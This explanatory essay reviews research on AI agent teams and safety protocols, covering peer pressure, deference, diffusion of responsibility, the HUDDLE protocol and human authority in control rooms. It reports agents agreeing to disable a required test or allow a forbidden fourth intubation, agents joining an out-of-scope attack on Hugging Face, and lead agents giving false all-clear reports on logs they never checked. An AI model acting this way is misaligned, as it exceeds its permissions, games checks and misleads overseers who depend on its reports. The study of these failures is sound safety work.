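Wu and colleagues found that leading models nearly always refuse when one teammate asks for an unsafe shortcut. In a software task, however, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed to disable a required test in 22 percent of runs when one person asked, and in 43 to 48 percent when four or more teammates backed the request. With fifteen neutral teammates the figure was 8 percent, so the increase came from the teammates' support, not the size of the team. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon never agreed.

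A simulated hospital task produced a similar result with another model, GLM-5.3. The emergency protocol forbade a fourth attempt to insert a breathing tube, but a teammate wanted to make one. The model allowed it in 19 percent of runs when only that teammate asked, and in 42 percent when fifteen others supported the request.

Agents often see the problem and still go along with it, much as the Portland crew mentioned the fuel without insisting. In 46 percent of 5,415 failed runs across all the tasks, the model had named the problem before it failed. For the five strongest models, the share was 62 percent. In a real case in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test joined an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they had recognised that the attack was out of scope. Wu and colleagues quote the evaluation group METR, which attributed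 this partly to "a general inclination to help their 'peers'".

In a cockpit, the danger was that juniors would defer to the captain. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a senior agent defers to its juniors. In one task, an agent acting as chair of a scientific conference decided whether to accept a real paper. Three vague reviews argued against the conference's actual decision, and one detailed review argued for it. Across eight models, the chair followed the vague majority in 48 percent of cases. Chairs that saw only the paper reached the decision the vague reviews favored 31 percent of the time, so the reviews account for about 17 percentage points of that 48 percent.

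A prompt that spelled out the chair's duties, including the duty not to count votes, lowered the 48 percent to 28 percent. The chairs became more independent, but they also agreed less often with the majority when its reviews were detailed and matched the real decision. Agreement in those cases fell from 99 percent to 91 percent.

Adding a more senior agent made little difference. One agent recommended a decision and another made it, and without the prompt the two agreed in 933 of the 944 cases that had a vague majority. That may not be deference to rank, because both had read the same paper and reviews. But a second agent adds little protection if it almost always agrees with the first.

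### Assuming that someone else has checked

People are often less likely to act on a problem when others could act instead, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect among AI agents by comparing a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

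In the main task, the agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose which to favour. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases the program caught. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program scored about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's.

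Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts. Teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did. Each programmer had a module to write and tended to stay within it. Users often want this from an agent, but here it left nobody responsible for whether the program missed patients.

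The researchers then tried several remedies. The table shows how many percentage points each one added to the ordinary team's average safety score. The other task involved a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation.

| Change to the team | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Replace it with a single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Add a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Have the manager write a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
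| Name one programmer as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. Neither telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety nor having the agents review one another's work reliably closed the gap. Naming one agent as safety lead was enough to match the single agent on average on the sepsis task, but it had almost no effect by itself on the recommender, where even the combination closed only about two-thirds of the gap.

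Diffusion of responsibility also explains more of the gap on the sepsis task than on the recommender. Differences in testing, discovering and fixing accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task, but only 16 percent on the recommender, where the effect could have been due to chance. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so even the 84 percent figure doesn't prove that they caused the gap. The evidence for the effect of naming a lead is stronger, because the researchers assigned that condition at random.

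The safety lead had no licence, salary or reputation to lose. Its effect on the sepsis task suggests that accountability works in people partly by settling who should check and who may act, and that this function can carry over to AI agents without any threat of punishment.

A lead agent can still report on work it has not checked. Wu and colleagues asked models to review the work of up to sixteen teammates, one of whom had deleted log entries to hide a forbidden change. A review counted as a false all-clear if the model checked only some logs, missed the deletion and made a claim about all of them. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 never gave a false all-clear with one or four teammates, but they gave one in 74 percent of runs with sixteen. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol opened every log. Software could require this by rejecting a report on any log the lead has not opened.

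### HUDDLE, a protocol for robot teams

A designer can also build the habits of a good crew into the order of a conversation. Teymoorianfard, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) did this in *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* with HUDDLE, a protocol inspired partly by surgical checklists and CRM. Their teams usually had three simulated robots, each running a model that takes in images and text. Each robot had its own camera view and often private facts, and the team had to decide whether to go ahead with a task or hold.

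In one case, one robot had the rule that fruit with black dots is spoiled, but only another robot could see that the tomato in a sandwich had black dots. When the robots talked freely, the first never mentioned the rule, and the team served the sandwich. HUDDLE would have elicited the rule before the vote.

| Stage | What each robot does |
|---|---|
| Grounding | Names what it can't see or doesn't know, and asks teammates about it |
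| Share | Reports its private facts, then what it sees that bears on them, without voting |
| Assess | Marks each condition as satisfied, failed or unknown, using only reported evidence, and plans how to fill the gaps |
| Discuss | Argues from these assessments and revises its vote |
| Challenge (optional) | Confirms or changes its vote; if a minority still wants to hold, the team holds |

Robots that could move to gather information also had to announce each move and let their teammates review it first. The Challenge stage gives a lone objector the power that the Portland flight engineer lacked, although most of the improvement came from the earlier stages.

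HUDDLE raised the share of correct decisions by up to 18 percentage points in a kitchen, 38 in a living room, 42 in a bedroom and 17 in a hospital. The largest gain was with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the bedroom task, where robots had to find out whether a patient had already received a medicine. It reached 85 percent, while a team that always held would have scored 50 percent. Simpler changes, such as telling the robots to share everything, allowing more rounds or enlarging the team, did not consistently help.

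GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon had little room to improve in the three household settings, where they were almost always right without the protocol. In a hard version of the hospital task, they gained 8 and 17 points. Each setting had only 12 cases, so 8 points is one case.

The hospital task also showed that sharing a fact did not ensure that the robots used it. The team had to decide whether a patient could safely enter an MRI scanner, and the records contained decoys such as a patient with a similar name. The other five models did an easier version. Among their runs that ended in a wrong decision, HUDDLE reduced the rate at which robots never shared a required fact from 89 to 34 percent, but the rate at which the team ignored a shared fact rose from 28 to 55 percent. Teymoorianfard and colleagues explain that a team can't ignore a fact it never hears, so better sharing moved the difficulty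 to the next step. The rise may also have occurred because the cases that HUDDLE failed to fix were the most confusing ones.

A protocol also needs a model that can do the underlying reasoning. HUDDLE raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small model, from 57 to 85 percent in the living room, but the model stayed below 50 percent in the kitchen with or without it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on 1,102 records of successful teamwork by stronger models. This further training is the closest parallel to simulator practice for people. The fine-tuned model scored 82 percent in both rooms when the robots talked freely, and 93 and 92 percent with HUDDLE.

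### Who may speak and who may decide

HUDDLE's robots speak in rounds, which suits a single decision, but a control room runs all day and alarms arrive while people are talking. In *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications*, Hildebrandt (2026) considers how agents might support nuclear power plant operators. This is a design argument that Hildebrandt did not test in a trial.

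In the proposed system, one agent watches alarms, another finds the relevant procedures, and a third challenges claims that lack evidence. If every agent received every message, several might answer the same question at once. Each would also work from a snapshot of the conversation, so its answer could be out of date before it finished writing. Hildebrandt therefore suggests addressing messages to a named agent when the order of replies matters, much as a controller begins a transmission with a call sign.

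An agent with nothing to add would send a "pass" message giving the reason, for example that the question lies outside its role. Operators could then distinguish an agent that had considered the question from one that had crashed. Silence from an agent would be ambiguous, just as a controller's silence is after a radio readback. The risk of allowing passes is that every agent passes and none answers the question.

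Hildebrandt also distinguishes kinds of authority that people tend to confuse. An agent might be allowed to summarise but not to recommend, and the alarm agent would be an authority on the alarms it had just read but not on their causes. Agents could read plant data, but only people could give commands.

A person can exercise that authority only if they can follow what is happening. An operator who returns to a hundred new messages can't supervise well by reading them in order. Hildebrandt proposes that operators should be able to pause the agents and ask what has changed, what they disagree about and what evidence supports a recommendation. The test would be whether an operator who has been away can quickly identify the plant's state and the decisions they need to make.

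Software can enforce some of these limits. Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, built two CRM rules into a software copilot for a simulated air taxi. The copilot waits for the pilot to acknowledge its reports, and the pilot makes the final decision. The researchers proved mathematically that their model of the team met certain safety requirements, including that the aircraft keeps using a position sensor if the pilot rejects a warning about it. They postponed studying what happens when the pilot doesn't respond.

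That copilot followed hand-written rules, which made the proof possible. Nobody can prove in the same way what a language model will write. But designers could put a small program of this kind between the model and its tools.

### What could stand in for training and accountability

None of these measures replaces everything that a trained person brings, but each covers part of it.

| What the procedures assumed | What could stand in for it | What it leaves out |
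|---|---|---|
| Practice until the procedure holds under load | Software that blocks an action until the agent has completed the required step; fine-tuning on good examples | Software can check that the agent sent a restatement, but not that it understood the instruction |
| A licence that can be lost | The company withdraws an agent's permissions after a serious failure, and tests each new model before granting them | The agent may not behave any better because of the threat, and a person still has to answer for the harm |
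| Experience that makes an odd instruction stand out | A document stating what is normal and what is dangerous; a step that lists what remains unknown | Designers can describe only the oddities they foresee |
| Permission to challenge a superior | A named lead who can stop or change the work; a rule that a persistent minority halts it; a person who decides | Leads can miss things, and easy objections can halt safe work |

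Prompts are the easiest substitute to add and could go in any row of the table. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, prompts reduced failures but did not eliminate them, and an agent can lose a prompt's rules when it summarises its own work. Prompts are therefore weak protection when an action cannot be undone.

Withdrawing an agent's permissions is the least tested substitute for human accountability. The prospect of losing a licence affects how people work on every shift, including those without an accident. An agent that starts each job with no memory of the last has no comparable history to influence its work. The incentive falls instead on the company that chose the model and set its permissions, so it is important to record which company that was.

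### Whether capable models will need such protocols

Better models may make much of this unnecessary. Without a protocol, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon solved household tasks that slightly older models had failed. In the software task, Astra resisted every group that Wu and colleagues set against it and checked all sixteen logs. Across their benchmark, general capability predicted much of how well a model worked in a team.

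A company that owns all its agents may not need them to confer. When Teymoorianfard and colleagues gave every robot all the images and facts in the living room, GPT-5.6 Luna was right every time, compared with 55 percent of the time when the information was split. Pooling the facts is simpler than designing a conversation to collect them, unless a privacy rule or rival owner keeps them apart.

Still, more capable models have not reliably been better at teamwork. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models that Srinivasan and colleagues tested, had the largest gap between team and single agent on the sepsis task and the smallest on the recommender. In Xie and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 came first on both a general capability index and their combined score for senior agents, but GLM-5.3 was third of eight on the index and last on the score. Wu and colleagues found that models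 of nearly equal capability differed by up to 11 points in teamwork.

More reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. When Wu and colleagues let six models reason for longer, five improved by 2.7 to 5.7 points overall. The models took the initiative more often, but they also gave in more easily to a teammate who pressed for a worse deal.

These comparisons are limited because Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, none of them the latest, and because eight models are too few to show how capability relates to how senior agents behave. The performance of the best models in each study may also soon be ordinary.

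But people tend to give more capable agents harder work. In the easy version of the hospital task, Astra and Argon were right 92 percent of the time without a protocol, and giving a single model all the robots' information made no meaningful difference. In the hard version, a single model with all the information did meaningfully better than the teams, and HUDDLE recovered some of that loss. A company that drops a protocol because its agents don't need it for their current work would have to test them again before giving them harder tasks.
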